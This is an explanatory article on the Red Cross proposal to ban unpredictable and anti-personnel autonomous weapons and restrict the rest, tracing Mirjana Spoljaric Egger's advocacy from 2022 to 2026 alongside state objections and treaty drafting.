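# Mirjana Spoljaric Egger and the Red Cross proposal to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest

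## What the Red Cross recommended in May 2021

An autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention once a person has activated it. On 12 May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended that states adopt new legally binding rules on these weapons. The rules would ban those with unpredictable effects and those that target people, and restrict all the others. Peter Maurer, the ICRC's president at the time, presented the proposal to diplomats. Mirjana Spoljaric Egger took over from him in October 2022 and has argued for it since, in speeches and in two joint appeals with the UN Secretary-General.

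### The ICRC and the weapons convention

The ICRC was founded in 1863 and is based in Geneva. Its staff visit prisoners of war, bring food and medical supplies into war zones, and remind warring parties of their duties under international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that limits how wars are fought and protects people who are not, or are no longer, fighting. The ICRC's *Our mandate and mission* uses the phrase "guardians of international humanitarian law", but the ICRC cannot make that law itself. The statutes of the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement give it the task to "prepare any development" of IHL, and states adopt the treaties (ICRC, 2017). For the Geneva Conventions, the ICRC wrote the first drafts in consultation with governments, and diplomatic conferences then debated, changed and adopted them.

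States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which had 128 states parties in November 2026 (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). According to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, the treaty consists of a framework convention with general provisions and five protocols, each of which bans or restricts a different type of weapon. States can add protocols, as they did in 1995 when they banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them. They review the treaty every five years.

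Talks on autonomous weapons began in the CCW in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts, open to every state party, has led them since 2017. The CCW works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. Stop Killer Robots' campaign briefing *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) identifies Article 8 of the convention as one way around this, because it allows a majority of the parties to convene a conference to negotiate a new protocol.

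### How an autonomous weapon comes to strike

Suppose an army wants to destroy a certain model of armoured vehicle. The weapon's makers first load a target profile, the general description that will trigger a strike, such as the vehicle's outline, heat or radar signature, or typical speed. A commander then picks an area and a time and activates the weapon. Its sensors measure the surroundings, and software compares the measurements with the profile. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) lists heat, light, movement, shape, weight and sound among the things such sensors measure. When the readings match the profile, the weapon fires without a person confirming the strike.

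The commander has therefore chosen a kind of target, an area and a period. Which vehicle the weapon hits, and exactly when and where, depends on what passes the sensors. In the background paper to its 2021 position, the ICRC (2021) turned this into a simple test of whether a person chooses the specific target.

A weapon doesn't need artificial intelligence to count as autonomous under this definition. A landmine, which goes off under a footstep or a wheel, is a crude example. The definition also covers guns that shoot down missiles approaching a warship, "active protection" systems that do the same for tanks, and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until their sensors find a radar to attack. It doesn't cover a missile that only steers itself to a target its operator has picked.

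Many remote-controlled weapons already find and track targets unaided, and the ICRC warned that a software upgrade, or just a change of doctrine, would let them fire unaided as well. In 2021, sentry guns at some borders and bases already picked out human targets, although as far as the ICRC knew, a person still had to authorise the shot. Armed forces have reasons to let weapons fire without that approval. They could attack faster, close areas to the enemy without posting soldiers to watch them, keep drones attacking when jamming cuts the radio link, and use more drones than they have people to fly them.

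### Two bans and a set of limits

The position, as the ICRC published it, makes three recommendations to states.

1. Rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, preferably by a ban on those whose design or manner of use means that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained".
2. Rule out the use of autonomous weapons to target human beings, preferably by a ban on those "designed or used to apply force against persons". These are anti-personnel autonomous weapons.
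3. Regulate the design and use of all the others through a combination of four kinds of limit:
   - limits on the types of target, such as allowing only objects that are military by nature;
   - limits on how long the weapon operates, over what area and on what scale, so that a person can exercise judgement over a specific attack;
   - limits on the situations of use, such as allowing it only where there are no civilians or civilian objects;
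   - requirements for effective human supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation.

The first two recommendations are prohibitions and make up one tier, and the third makes up the other. Diplomats came to call this the two-tier approach. The limits in the second tier apply only to weapons that neither ban covers. By December, Maurer (2021) was using this structure in *Autonomous weapon systems raise ethical concerns for society*, calling for a ban on unpredictable weapons and those that target people, and strict regulation of the rest.

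"Designed or used" means that a weapon built to hit tanks falls under the second ban as soon as someone uses it against infantry. The ICRC also asked for some limit on targets, and the words "such as" show that "military by nature" was only an example of one. That phrase covers warships, military radars and missiles, which stay military however they are being used. A lorry or a house becomes a lawful target only through its military use or purpose, and may later stop being one.

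### The reasons for each part

The first ban rests mainly on an existing rule of customary IHL, which forbids indiscriminate weapons: those that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. The ICRC reasoned that people can do neither with an autonomous weapon if they cannot reasonably anticipate what will set it off. They also could not explain afterwards why it hit a particular person, which makes it hard to hold anyone to account. A treaty would mostly clarify here which weapons the law already forbids.

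Some of the unpredictability comes from the surroundings, and it grows with longer missions, wider areas and busier streets. Some can also come from the software, because machine learning, in which a program builds its own model from data, often produces a process that people can barely explain. The ICRC accepted that every autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable, because no user knows the exact target. The scope of the ban therefore depends on the word "sufficiently", and the position gives no way to measure it.

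The case for the second ban starts with ethics. A person who decides whether to kill can be morally responsible for the decision, can recognise the target as a human being, and can hold back even when the law permits the shot. None of this happens when a sensor match triggers the strike, and the ICRC called the result "death by algorithm". The legal argument concerns civilians and people who are hors de combat (out of the fight through wounds, surrender or capture). Whether someone is a lawful target depends on conduct and intent, and can change between launch and strike. There are too many ways to surrender, or to react to a wound, for a target profile to capture them. The ICRC did not declare every such use illegal, but it found it "difficult to envisage" realistic combat in which these weapons would not carry a significant risk of violations.

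Adopting this ban would therefore require states to do more than restate existing law. In support of the ban, the ICRC said it knew of no anti-personnel autonomous weapons in use except landmines. It also pointed to the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, as Spoljaric later would.

The ICRC contrasted weapons that target people with weapons that target "unmanned military objects such as missiles", but a footnote quotes an earlier report, written jointly with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), in which the two organisations acknowledged that the same ethical concerns could arise over inhabited aircraft, vehicles and buildings. Under the 2021 scheme, an autonomous weapon could still kill a tank crew by striking a vehicle that no person specifically chose. The second ban depends on what the weapon is aimed at, which is workable for a treaty but doesn't fully match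 the moral argument behind the ban.

The third recommendation addresses the danger that circumstances change after launch. For example, the enemy may stop using a civilian vehicle, or a family may drive into the area. Each limit reduces that danger, and most of them match how armed forces already used these weapons in 2021, which was mainly against clearly military objects, for short periods, away from civilians, and with an operator watching. The ICRC wanted these practices written into law because military investment pointed towards longer missions, more kinds of target, and use in cities.

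Supporters of autonomous weapons often argue that the machines will comply with IHL better than humans do. The ICRC rejected this comparison because humans use the weapon in either case and answer for it. It held that the proper comparison is between people who strike targets they have chosen and people who release a weapon without choosing its specific targets. This reasoning establishes who is responsible, but does not by itself show which practice kills fewer civilians. The ICRC inferred its answer to that question from how the weapons function, without casualty figures.

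### Four weapons under the scheme

The position sets no numerical limits, so the figures here are only illustrative.

Neither ban would apply to a warship's missile defence system on the open sea. The system targets small objects closing at great speed, and an incoming missile is neither a person nor a civilian object. The system would also meet the limits without changes, because the target is military by nature, no civilians are nearby, and the crew can shut it down. Its use beside a busy shipping lane would need to be reassessed.

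Another example is a loitering munition that an army launches to seek tanks for 30 minutes over a fixed square, five kilometres on each side. If its sensors reliably tell tanks from other vehicles, the first ban does not apply, and the second does not apply because its targets are vehicles. The army would still have to meet the proposed limits on use. A bus at 50 kilometres an hour covers 25 kilometres in half an hour, so civilian traffic can enter a square that was empty at launch well before the time runs out. The army would have to close the roads, choose a more remote area or shorten the flight. It would also need a working link to call off the attack, which reduces one of the main military advantages of autonomy, the ability to keep attacking when communications are jammed. The ICRC did not specify in 2021 what should happen when the link fails.

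If the army keeps the same airframe, half-hour period and square area but replaces the tank profile with the shape and heat of a human body, the second ban applies. It applies even if the area holds only enemy soldiers or an operator is watching.

The last weapon also targets tanks, but its software keeps learning after launch and changes what it classifies as a tank. The first ban applies to it, however empty the area is. The background paper gives this example of machine learning changing the targeting parameters over time. Learning that affected only navigation would be treated differently, because the concern is about changes that affect the use of force. It is less clear whether the ban covers a system that is trained beforehand and then frozen. In *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, the ICRC's adviser Neil Davison put weapons that learn targets during use under the ban,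 then added "perhaps machine learning-controlled autonomous weapons in general". That possible extension would cover many future weapons.

### How Maurer presented it

Maurer announced the position to diplomats in an online briefing. The example that stands out in his speech, *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, is a weapon whose sensors respond to civilian buses because they resemble soldiers' transport vehicles. It begins striking every bus over a wide area, and the user cannot switch it off. Because the weapon is aimed at vehicles, the example supports the first ban and the limits on area and supervision, but offers little support for the ban on targeting people. For that ban, Maurer asked how injured soldiers would be spared if nobody was there to recognise that they were hors de combat.

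He cited two precedents to answer the worry that such rules would come too early. States renounced certain exploding bullets in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, and they prohibited blinding lasers more than a century later. He said that governments had acted on a new weapon technology both times, including with preventive action.

The main change in May 2021 was the demand for binding law. The ICRC had called for internationally agreed limits since 2015 and had already proposed the general types of limit, but it had left open whether they should be legal rules, policy standards or shared practices. Maurer now asked for legally binding rules, both to clarify how existing law constrains these weapons and to add to it where ethics required. A political declaration or guidance on good practice could still help alongside them. He told the diplomats that the recommendations would "need further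 elaboration" and invited their views so that the ICRC could refine them. States would decide whether to adopt new rules and what those rules should contain.

### First reactions

Human Rights Watch's *International Committee of the Red Cross Backs Killer Robot Ban* reported the next day that the ICRC wanted governments to ban fully autonomous weapons. That headline was broader than the ICRC's position, which would leave ship defences and many other autonomous weapons in service under restrictions. The article also noted that in recent decades states had adopted no international arms treaty without the ICRC's support and participation, which is a sound reason to take the news seriously. In *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, the advocacy group Article 36 focused more on the proposal's structure, hoping that a combination of prohibitions and regulations would get diplomats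 past years of talking at cross purposes.

Frank Sauer, a researcher at the University of the Federal Armed Forces in Munich, called the announcement "potentially game-changing" in Defense One's *Red Cross Calls for More Limits on Autonomous Weapons*. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, thought many states would be guided by it. If they were, he said, "expect the debate to pivot to the meaning of various terms". His first example was what counts as an unpredictable autonomous weapon.

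The Group of Governmental Experts met in August. In *CCW Group of Governmental Experts August 2021 meeting analysis*, Moyes (2021) proposed that a system is sufficiently predictable only if people can understand how it functions, rely on it, and limit it in time and space. The ICRC had placed limits on duration and area in its second tier, but on that reading they also help to decide whether a weapon falls into the first. France and Germany wanted to reject "fully autonomous" weapons in a political text. Moyes pointed out that the draft then under discussion defined these as systems outside any human command, which no army is likely to build.

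The ICRC's limits on targets met resistance even from governments that were open to some rules. In *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, her survey of the year for SIPRI, Bruun recorded a split over the proposal to limit these weapons to targets that are military objects by nature and to rule out human targets. Argentina, Palestine and the Philippines supported it, while France, the Netherlands and Switzerland doubted that it was legally feasible. Many of the major military powers warned against regulating too early, the United States promoted a code of conduct instead, and Russia held that existing law was enough.

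Support for the two-tier approach nevertheless grew. Bruun saw near agreement on banning weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL, though that wording leaves open whether to ban weapons that target people. Delegations could not agree on which weapons belonged in which tier, and the expert group failed to agree on substantive recommendations for that December's review conference.

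## Spoljaric Egger's first statements and the 2023 appeal with the United Nations

Spoljaric became ICRC president on 1 October 2022, when Maurer left after ten years in the post. According to the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA 2021), she is the first woman to lead the ICRC and had headed the ministry's UN division before joining the UN Development Programme in 2018. There she ran the bureau for Europe and the Commonwealth of Independent States, as the ICRC noted when it announced her election.

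The proposal she inherited was the ICRC's alone. The wider International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, which also includes national societies such as the Norwegian Red Cross, had no common position on it. The Movement's *Towards a Movement position on autonomous weapon systems* (2022) records a workshop that February at which many national societies wanted a common position. One society said it could not have had its dialogue with its government without the ICRC's recommendations. Another asked whether national and non-binding measures also deserved attention, since some of the states developing these weapons might stay away from treaty talks. The panel replied that a treaty with wide membership can influence even states that don't join at the start.

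### The Luxembourg speech

Spoljaric at first kept to Maurer's proposal. In February 2023, she addressed Latin American and Caribbean governments meeting in Costa Rica. In her *ICRC president statement to the Regional Conference* (2023), she explicitly asked for both of the 2021 bans and for strict constraints on all other autonomous weapons. She also reminded the governments that they had helped protect the ban on cluster munitions from weaker standards in the CCW, where nine years of talks on autonomous weapons had made little progress.

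She set out a fuller argument at a conference in Luxembourg on 26 April. Spoljaric (2023) warned that many remote-controlled weapons could become autonomous "with just a software update or a change in doctrine". The ICRC had made the same point in 2021. The airframe, sensors and warhead can stay the same, so a treaty that banned a type of hardware would not cover the change, and an outside inspector might not notice it. Spoljaric did not discuss how to verify compliance.

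She gave loitering munitions as an example. As far as the ICRC knew, operators still guided most of these to a target they had chosen, but some armed forces and manufacturers had said they intended to let the munitions strike targets that no operator had chosen. She then cited anti-personnel landmines, which most states banned in 1997, as evidence of the harm done when the person who places a weapon does not choose who will set it off or when.

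Spoljaric Egger argued for new law mainly because states disagree about which limits IHL places on autonomous weapons. She said that IHL already constrains these weapons, but that a treaty would settle what the limits are, strengthen protection and answer the ethical concerns. The disagreement also makes a treaty harder to get, because a government that interprets the existing rules loosely has little reason to accept a strict interpretation in a treaty.

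Spoljaric ended by asking for "a legally binding instrument regulating autonomous weapon systems". She praised Luxembourg and Costa Rica for recognising the need for specific prohibitions, but did not list the two bans. She had named both two months earlier, so this was probably a change of emphasis rather than position.

### How far the landmine comparison holds

Autonomous weapons most resemble mines in how they work, because in both cases a person acts first and the strike comes later. The CCW's amended protocol on mines applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment someone lays the mine. In its October 2025 paper on autonomous weapons and the law, the ICRC argued that, in the same way, a commander who activates an autonomous weapon must judge at that moment whether every strike it might make would be lawful.

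The history of mine law also resembles the two-tier approach. States agreed to restrict mines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996, with rules on fencing, monitoring and how long a mine may stay live. A year later most of them decided that these rules were not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them, but there is no such ban on anti-vehicle mines.

Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that the standard definition, shared by the ICRC and the US Department of Defense, is broad enough to cover landmines, and they consider that breadth a problem for the debate. If mines are autonomous weapons by definition, their likeness to newer autonomous weapons doesn't alone show that the newer ones will do similar harm. It also matters how much of the damage from mines came from the feature Spoljaric singled out, that the user does not choose the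 victim, and how much came from their other features.

Some of those other features make mines more dangerous than mobile autonomous weapons. A mine can kill decades after a war has ended, while a loitering munition comes down when its fuel or battery runs out. The ICRC noted that armed forces have used mines far less restrictively than other autonomous weapons, which operators nearly always supervise. A camera with good software can also sometimes tell a soldier from a child, which a pressure plate cannot do. However, an army can map and fence a minefield, while the user of a mobile autonomous weapon, as Spoljaric said, may not even know where it will strike.

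The ICRC has a partial answer on duration, because the 1996 rules already limited how long some mines stayed live and most states still preferred a ban. In a Q&A published before the CCW's November 2026 review conference, the ICRC added that armed forces could in theory use anti-personnel weapons such as landmines lawfully, but overwhelmingly do not. This is a reasonable argument for banning autonomous weapons that target people, but a much weaker one for banning a supervised weapon that searches for tanks over empty ground for half an hour.

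Landmines are also a weak precedent for acting early, since states banned them only after they had maimed civilians in many wars, and some military powers still refuse to give them up. The bans on exploding bullets and blinding lasers, which Maurer cited, are better precedents. The ICRC considers them the most successful of their kind because no army had yet deployed the weapons.

### The joint appeal of October 2023

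On 5 October 2023 Spoljaric and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, jointly called on political leaders to open negotiations on a legally binding instrument and conclude them by 2026 (Guterres and Spoljaric, 2023). Guterres had already proposed the 2026 deadline in July in *A New Agenda for Peace*, a United Nations policy brief for member states. In 2021 the ICRC had asked only for limits "in a timely manner".

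The deadline gave states a little over three years. Human Rights Watch (2023) counted 100 states on record in favour of negotiating a treaty. The CCW's next review conference was due in 2026, but Guterres and Spoljaric did not tie the deadline to it or say which forum should host the talks.

| Subject | May 2021 position | October 2023 appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable weapons | Ban those whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained" | Ban those that function so that their effects "cannot be predicted" |
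| Weapons that target people | Ban those "designed or used to apply force against persons" | A "moral line"; ban machines with "the power and discretion to take lives without human involvement" |
| All other autonomous weapons | Limits on targets, duration, area, scale and situations of use; human supervision | The same kinds of limit, without the 2021 examples |
| Machine learning | A possible source of opacity | "Unacceptably dangerous" as a means of control |
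| Form | Binding rules, with policy standards and guidance alongside | A legally binding instrument |
| Deadline | None | 2026 |

Some of these differences would matter in a treaty. The newer wording omits "sufficiently", so its ban on unpredictable weapons could in theory cover every autonomous weapon, since the ICRC had accepted in 2021 that all of them are unpredictable to a degree. However, it might allow a weapon that performs consistently in tests but whose workings nobody can explain, which the 2021 wording would prohibit.

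The part about people is harder to interpret. Guterres and Spoljaric called the autonomous targeting of humans a line "that we must not cross", then demanded a legal ban on machines with "the power and discretion to take lives". Guterres had used nearly the same sentence in July and had also called such machines "morally repugnant". JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) still quoted that phrase. Read broadly, the sentence covers a weapon that aims at a tank and kills its crew, which the ban on targeting people proposed in 2021 does not, but read strictly it covers almost nothing, because a person activates every autonomous weapon. The word "discretion" also fits badly with the ICRC's view that the decision to attack is always a human one.

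Further down, they said the new rules should ban unpredictable weapons and restrict "all other types". The next day, Human Rights Watch also summarised the treaty as one ban plus restrictions on everything else, and the UN News headline, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, mentioned only restrictions. Spoljaric almost certainly still wanted both bans, but a government that wanted only one could point to this passage.

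The restrictions are nearly the same as in 2021, but Guterres and Spoljaric did not repeat the examples of using these weapons only against objects that are military by nature, or only where there are no civilians. Some European governments had doubted in 2021 that the limit on targets was feasible, and the shorter wording gives negotiators more flexibility.

Guterres and Spoljaric also argued in the appeal that governments may be more willing to go to war if autonomous weapons seem to reduce the risk to soldiers and civilians. This argument is absent from the 2021 position. They offered no evidence for it, and it concerns starting wars, whereas IHL governs how the parties fight them.

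### Machine learning and predictability

Guterres and Spoljaric gave weapons controlled by machine learning as an example of what states should ban, and described machine learning as "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself". Spoljaric had used a similar phrase in Costa Rica. Davison was more careful in his explainer, which includes two qualifications that the appeal lacks. He wrote that the software "writes itself in a way", and he put "perhaps" before extending the ban to machine learning in general.

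"Writes itself" loosely describes training. To build a program that recognises tanks, engineers collect thousands of labelled images, and a learning procedure compares the program's guesses with the labels. After each round, the procedure adjusts a very large set of internal numbers to reduce the errors. The finished program is hard to explain because nobody wrote down what a tank looks like.

Engineers can then freeze the numbers before the weapon enters service. After that, the same sensor reading will give the same result, unless the engineers have built in some randomness. Testers can run the frozen model on, say, 10,000 recorded scenes and count how often it mistakes a bus for a tank.

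Other models keep adjusting their numbers while in use. After coming across several tanks under camouflage netting, such a model might gradually start to accept anything large and covered as a target, including a lorry under a tarpaulin. The testers could not have measured that risk, because the model changed after they tested it.

The claim in the appeal fits models that keep learning after launch much better than it fits frozen ones. On a narrow task against a plain background, such as recognising warships at sea, a frozen model's results may be very consistent. Lundgren and Wood make a related objection to definitions of autonomy that include learning during use. They argue that such a definition settles the debate in advance, because a weapon that learns in real time almost certainly cannot go through the testing an army must complete before fielding it. Guterres and Spoljaric did something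 similar when they attributed to all machine learning a defect that belongs most clearly to models that are still learning. Lundgren and Wood largely agree with the ICRC about those models, though.

The ICRC's fuller answer also covers software that doesn't rewrite itself. Its 2021 background paper treated opacity and change during use as separate problems, and in October 2025 the ICRC argued that using a weapon whose output nobody can understand, predict or explain is "tantamount to blind firing". A test score gives the number of failures in the scenes the testers chose, but if nobody knows why the model failed, nobody can say which unfamiliar scene will make it fail next. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) adds that autonomy makes this worse. When an opaque program only labels objects, a person still has to decide what to do, but if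 the same program is allowed to fire, it can make mistaken attacks that nobody could have foreseen.

A frozen model can also fail when conditions change. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. An enemy will also try to cause such errors through hacking, false signals and decoys, so the ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

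Armies will want to retrain the models in their weapons as the enemy adapts, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns that after an update or retraining, the weapon in use may no longer be the one that lawyers reviewed. The ICRC holds that states must repeat the legal review whenever such a change affects how the weapon selects or engages targets. Repeating the review is workable when updates are yearly but much harder when they are weekly.

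These arguments justify strict limits on where and for how long an army may rely on a frozen model, but they don't show that every such model is fundamentally unpredictable. By 2025 the ICRC was asking that users be able to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty", and a well-tested model with a narrow task might meet that standard. A ban on all machine learning would still allow many of the autonomous weapons now in service, because air-defence systems generally run on simple rules. It would mainly block future weapons, including loitering munitions that use machine learning to recognise tanks.

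The ICRC's later wording is more cautious than the appeal's. In 2025 it described weapons with machine learning as "likely" to have unpredictable effects. In its 2026 questions and answers, it said such effects were more likely with "non-deterministic forms of AI", meaning systems that can respond differently to the same input. A frozen model, which no longer learns, is usually deterministic but can still be opaque, so the ICRC continues to list opacity as a separate reason for the ban.

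## The case for both bans and the objections to it, 2024 to 2025

### The Vienna speech

Austria hosted a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024. More than 1,000 people attended, including some from 144 governments, according to *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a pledge text from the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent. In her *Statement by ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric to the Vienna Conference*, Spoljaric (2024) explicitly asked for both bans, which she had not done in Luxembourg. She also reversed the 2021 order and put weapons that target people first, calling the ethical risks "too stark" and the potential harm to protected persons too high. A ban on these weapons would add the most to existing law, and governments were least ready to accept it, so the new order suggests that she did not see it as the one to give up in negotiations.

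On unpredictable weapons, she said states could not let "opaque machine learning algorithms" control the use of force. The word "opaque" makes this narrower than the 2023 appeal, which condemned machine learning in general.

Her legal argument asked how a user can determine that an attack will not cause excessive civilian harm without knowing exactly what the weapon will strike, or where, or when. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A tank in an empty field and the same tank parked under a block of flats fit the same target profile, but a strike on the second could kill dozens of residents. The military advantage also varies, since destroying a tank driving into battle matters more than destroying one being towed to the rear. Whoever launches a munition to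 search for tanks has to weigh the harm against the advantage before knowing which tank it will find.

Human Rights Watch (2025) went further, arguing that a person must judge proportionality at the time of a specific attack because limits become less reliable the earlier they are set. The ICRC lets the commander make the judgement at activation, but only if the limits are tight enough for the commander to foresee every possible strike. On that view, Spoljaric's question supports limits on area and duration more than it supports a ban. The question also applies at least as much to weapons that target tanks, which need bigger warheads, as to weapons that target people. The legal case for the ban on targeting people depends instead on the danger to civilians and to soldiers who are hors de combat.

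Her ethical argument was that handing life-and-death decisions to sensors and software is "a dehumanizing process that undermines our shared humanity". A month earlier, the ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* had argued that the person who uses force loses agency and the person who dies loses dignity. This argument doesn't depend on error rates, so it would still apply if engineers built a sensor that recognised every surrender, even though much of the legal objection would disappear. However, nobody recognises the individual humanity of a soldier killed by a distant artillery shell either, which makes the ethical argument harder to press on a government that doesn't already share it.

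### The statement of May 2025

Spoljaric (2025) named neither ban in *Preserving human control over the use of force*, her statement to informal UN consultations on 12 May 2025. She recalled the joint appeal's request for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" and repeated its sentence about machines with the power and discretion to take lives. She also said the rolling text, the expert group's working draft of possible rules, was becoming a sound basis for negotiations. That praise is hard to reconcile with her position in Vienna, because in January 2026 the draft had no ban on weapons that target people. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked for one in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* and complained that the draft's existing prohibitions largely repeated IHL.

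In May 2025 Spoljaric broadened her concerns, asking what would follow if autonomous weapons spread to armed groups or if police used them. She said that humans must keep control of life-and-death decisions "whatever the context". International humanitarian law (IHL) applies only in armed conflict. Elsewhere, human rights law generally allows police to kill only when necessary to protect life. Unlike an enemy soldier, a suspect is not a lawful target simply for belonging to the other side. The case against autonomous weapons that target people is therefore stronger in policing than in war, though Spoljaric only asked about police use and proposed no rule for it.

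The ICRC's lawyers have not developed this part of her argument in detail. In its October 2025 paper on IHL, the ICRC left policing, human rights law and the risks of proliferation out of its analysis. The 2024 submission goes a little further. Its bans would apply "in all circumstances", which could include use by police, and would forbid transfers to anyone. They would also bind armed groups fighting in a member state's territory, although a government would struggle to enforce them against a group that assembles its own weapons from commercial drones.

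### From recommendations to treaty language

The ICRC wrote the submission, dated 19 March 2024, after the UN General Assembly asked for views on autonomous weapons. It included clauses that negotiators could copy into a treaty. The October 2025 paper sets out the legal reasoning. An updated version of the paper, dated December 2025, adds an executive summary and what the ICRC calls "various editorial updates".

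| Subject | May 2021 | March 2024 | October 2025, updated December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Selects and applies force to targets without human intervention | Designed to do so "without the need for human intervention after activation" | Close to 2021 |
| Unpredictable weapons | Ban if users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain the effects | Ban unless users can understand, predict and explain how the weapon functions, and predict and limit its effects | Ban covers both functioning and effects |
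| Weapons that target people | Ban if designed or used to apply force against persons | Ban if a person's "presence, proximity or contact" triggers them, or if the target profile represents a person | Ban if designed or used "to target humans directly" |
| Permitted targets | Limits, such as only objects military by nature | Only objects military by nature | Only objects military by nature |
| Civilians nearby | Limits, such as use only where there are none | Avoid concentrations of civilians | Use only where there are none |
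| Supervision | Effective, with timely intervention and deactivation | The same "to the maximum extent feasible", with self-destruction or self-neutralisation as a fallback | As in 2024 |

The change of definition is mostly a matter of wording, but the phrase "without the need for" means it also covers a weapon with an autonomous mode that its crew never switches on. The ICRC suggested that a treaty could exempt such a weapon from the restrictions while people operate it by hand, but it suggested no exemption from the bans, which also cover production and stockpiling. A state therefore could not keep a remote-controlled sentry gun that has a mode for shooting people autonomously, even if it never used that mode. This partly addresses Spoljaric's 2023 warning about software updates, although a state could still buy the gun without the autonomous software and write it later.

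The test for unpredictable weapons is stricter than in 2021. A user now has to understand how the weapon works, including what will trigger it, as well as foresee its effects. The submission's clause also omits the word "sufficiently", but the December 2025 executive summary uses it again, so the threshold is still open to negotiation.

For weapons that target people, the submission bases the ban on what triggers the weapon rather than whom it hits, using language from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The earlier wording, "apply force against persons", could have covered a strike on a tank with its crew inside, but the new clause does not cover a weapon triggered by the tank's outline. The new clause also appears to cover a small drone that searches for one named person by face. Under the ICRC's 2021 test of whether a person chooses the specific target, the drone's owner could have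 argued that someone had chosen it.

The restrictions changed the most. In 2021, the ICRC gave limiting targets to objects that are military by nature and keeping the weapons away from civilians as examples of what states might do. By October 2025, it proposed requiring both. Under the proposal, an army could not use an autonomous weapon against utility trucks that enemy soldiers had taken over because, as the ICRC pointed out, civilians fleeing the fighting may be driving similar ones. It also could not use one in an inhabited town, even against tanks.

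The ICRC moved the other way on supervision. With the qualification "to the maximum extent feasible", it accepts that an operator may lose contact with a weapon. A munition that nobody can recall must then be able to destroy or neutralise itself. The submission also requires a backup, such as a battery that runs flat, so that the weapon stops working once it no longer serves its military purpose. This fills a gap in the 2021 position and would still let armies attack when the enemy jams their radio links. A self-destruct timer does not protect a family that drives into the area before the time is up, so civilian protection depends more on the rule on keeping civilians out.

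In the submission, the ICRC also said that it would welcome a verification mechanism but did not want states to delay the bans until they had agreed on one. It noted that the CCW's protocols and the Biological Weapons Convention have no such mechanism.

### Whether existing law is enough

The United States made the fullest case against new law in its 2024 submission to the Secretary-General. It argued that IHL "already provides the applicable framework" for autonomous weapons, and said that states had used the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems for many years without legal controversy. It also warned that new bans could be "counterproductive from a humanitarian perspective" if they slowed the development of "smart" weapons and left armies with "dumb" ones. For example, software that combines data from several sensors can identify targets more accurately, and better information can give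 commanders time to watch a situation before they strike. Automatic logs could help investigators afterwards.

The United States did not reject the two-tier approach. With Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom, it had proposed draft articles whose first tier rules out weapons designed to target civilians, spread terror among them, cause harm that is always disproportionate, or operate outside commanders' responsibility. It wanted the expert group to work out how existing law applies before asking whether any gap remained.

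The United States hardened its tone after that. In a 2025 submission on military AI in general, under the heading "The Peril of Over-Regulation", it promised to resist restrictions that would inhibit legitimate innovation and dismissed "meaningful human control" as a political slogan. That year it also voted against a UN resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one in 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. At the expert group's March 2026 session, American delegates refused the term "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Russia also argues that existing law is enough, ThePrint reported.

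The ICRC replies, as Spoljaric did in 2023, that governments disagree about what the law requires, and the American draft supports this. Under that draft, soldiers may rely on a weapon's targeting functions if they act in good faith and with due diligence, and the diligence required depends partly on the alternatives and the urgency. The ICRC wants the commander to ensure that every possible strike will be lawful. Two officers applying these standards to the same loitering munition could reach opposite conclusions. That is a good reason to clarify the law, though not necessarily through a treaty.

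On civilian harm, the ICRC answered in 2021 that autonomy makes attacks less precise, because the user knows less about the target, and that limits on autonomous weapons still let armies use new technology to aim better. The second point is strong, because most of the American examples concern better information, which can help a person who still approves each shot. Where approval would take too long, as in missile defence, the ICRC's scheme generally allows the weapon. The first point is weaker, because a munition that examines a vehicle in the last seconds of its flight might avoid a mistake that a distant gunner would make.

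Both sides also appeal to the duty to take feasible precautions. The United States reads IHL as encouraging weapons with autonomous targeting when they put civilians at less risk. The ICRC argues that the same duty may require a commander to choose a weapon that somebody can still stop, if one is available. The right choice for a particular attack depends on how the available weapons perform, but the American submissions only describe what the technology could do and don't compare casualties.

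Human approval alone does not guarantee much. In their Lieber Institute article, Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani describe Israeli operators in Gaza who spent about twenty seconds on each person that a program called Lavender had marked as a target. They use this example to argue against the flexible American standard. It is also awkward for the ICRC, because a weapon that fires after a twenty-second approval is not autonomous under the ICRC's definition, so neither ban would apply to it.

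### Whether a treaty may protect soldiers from machines

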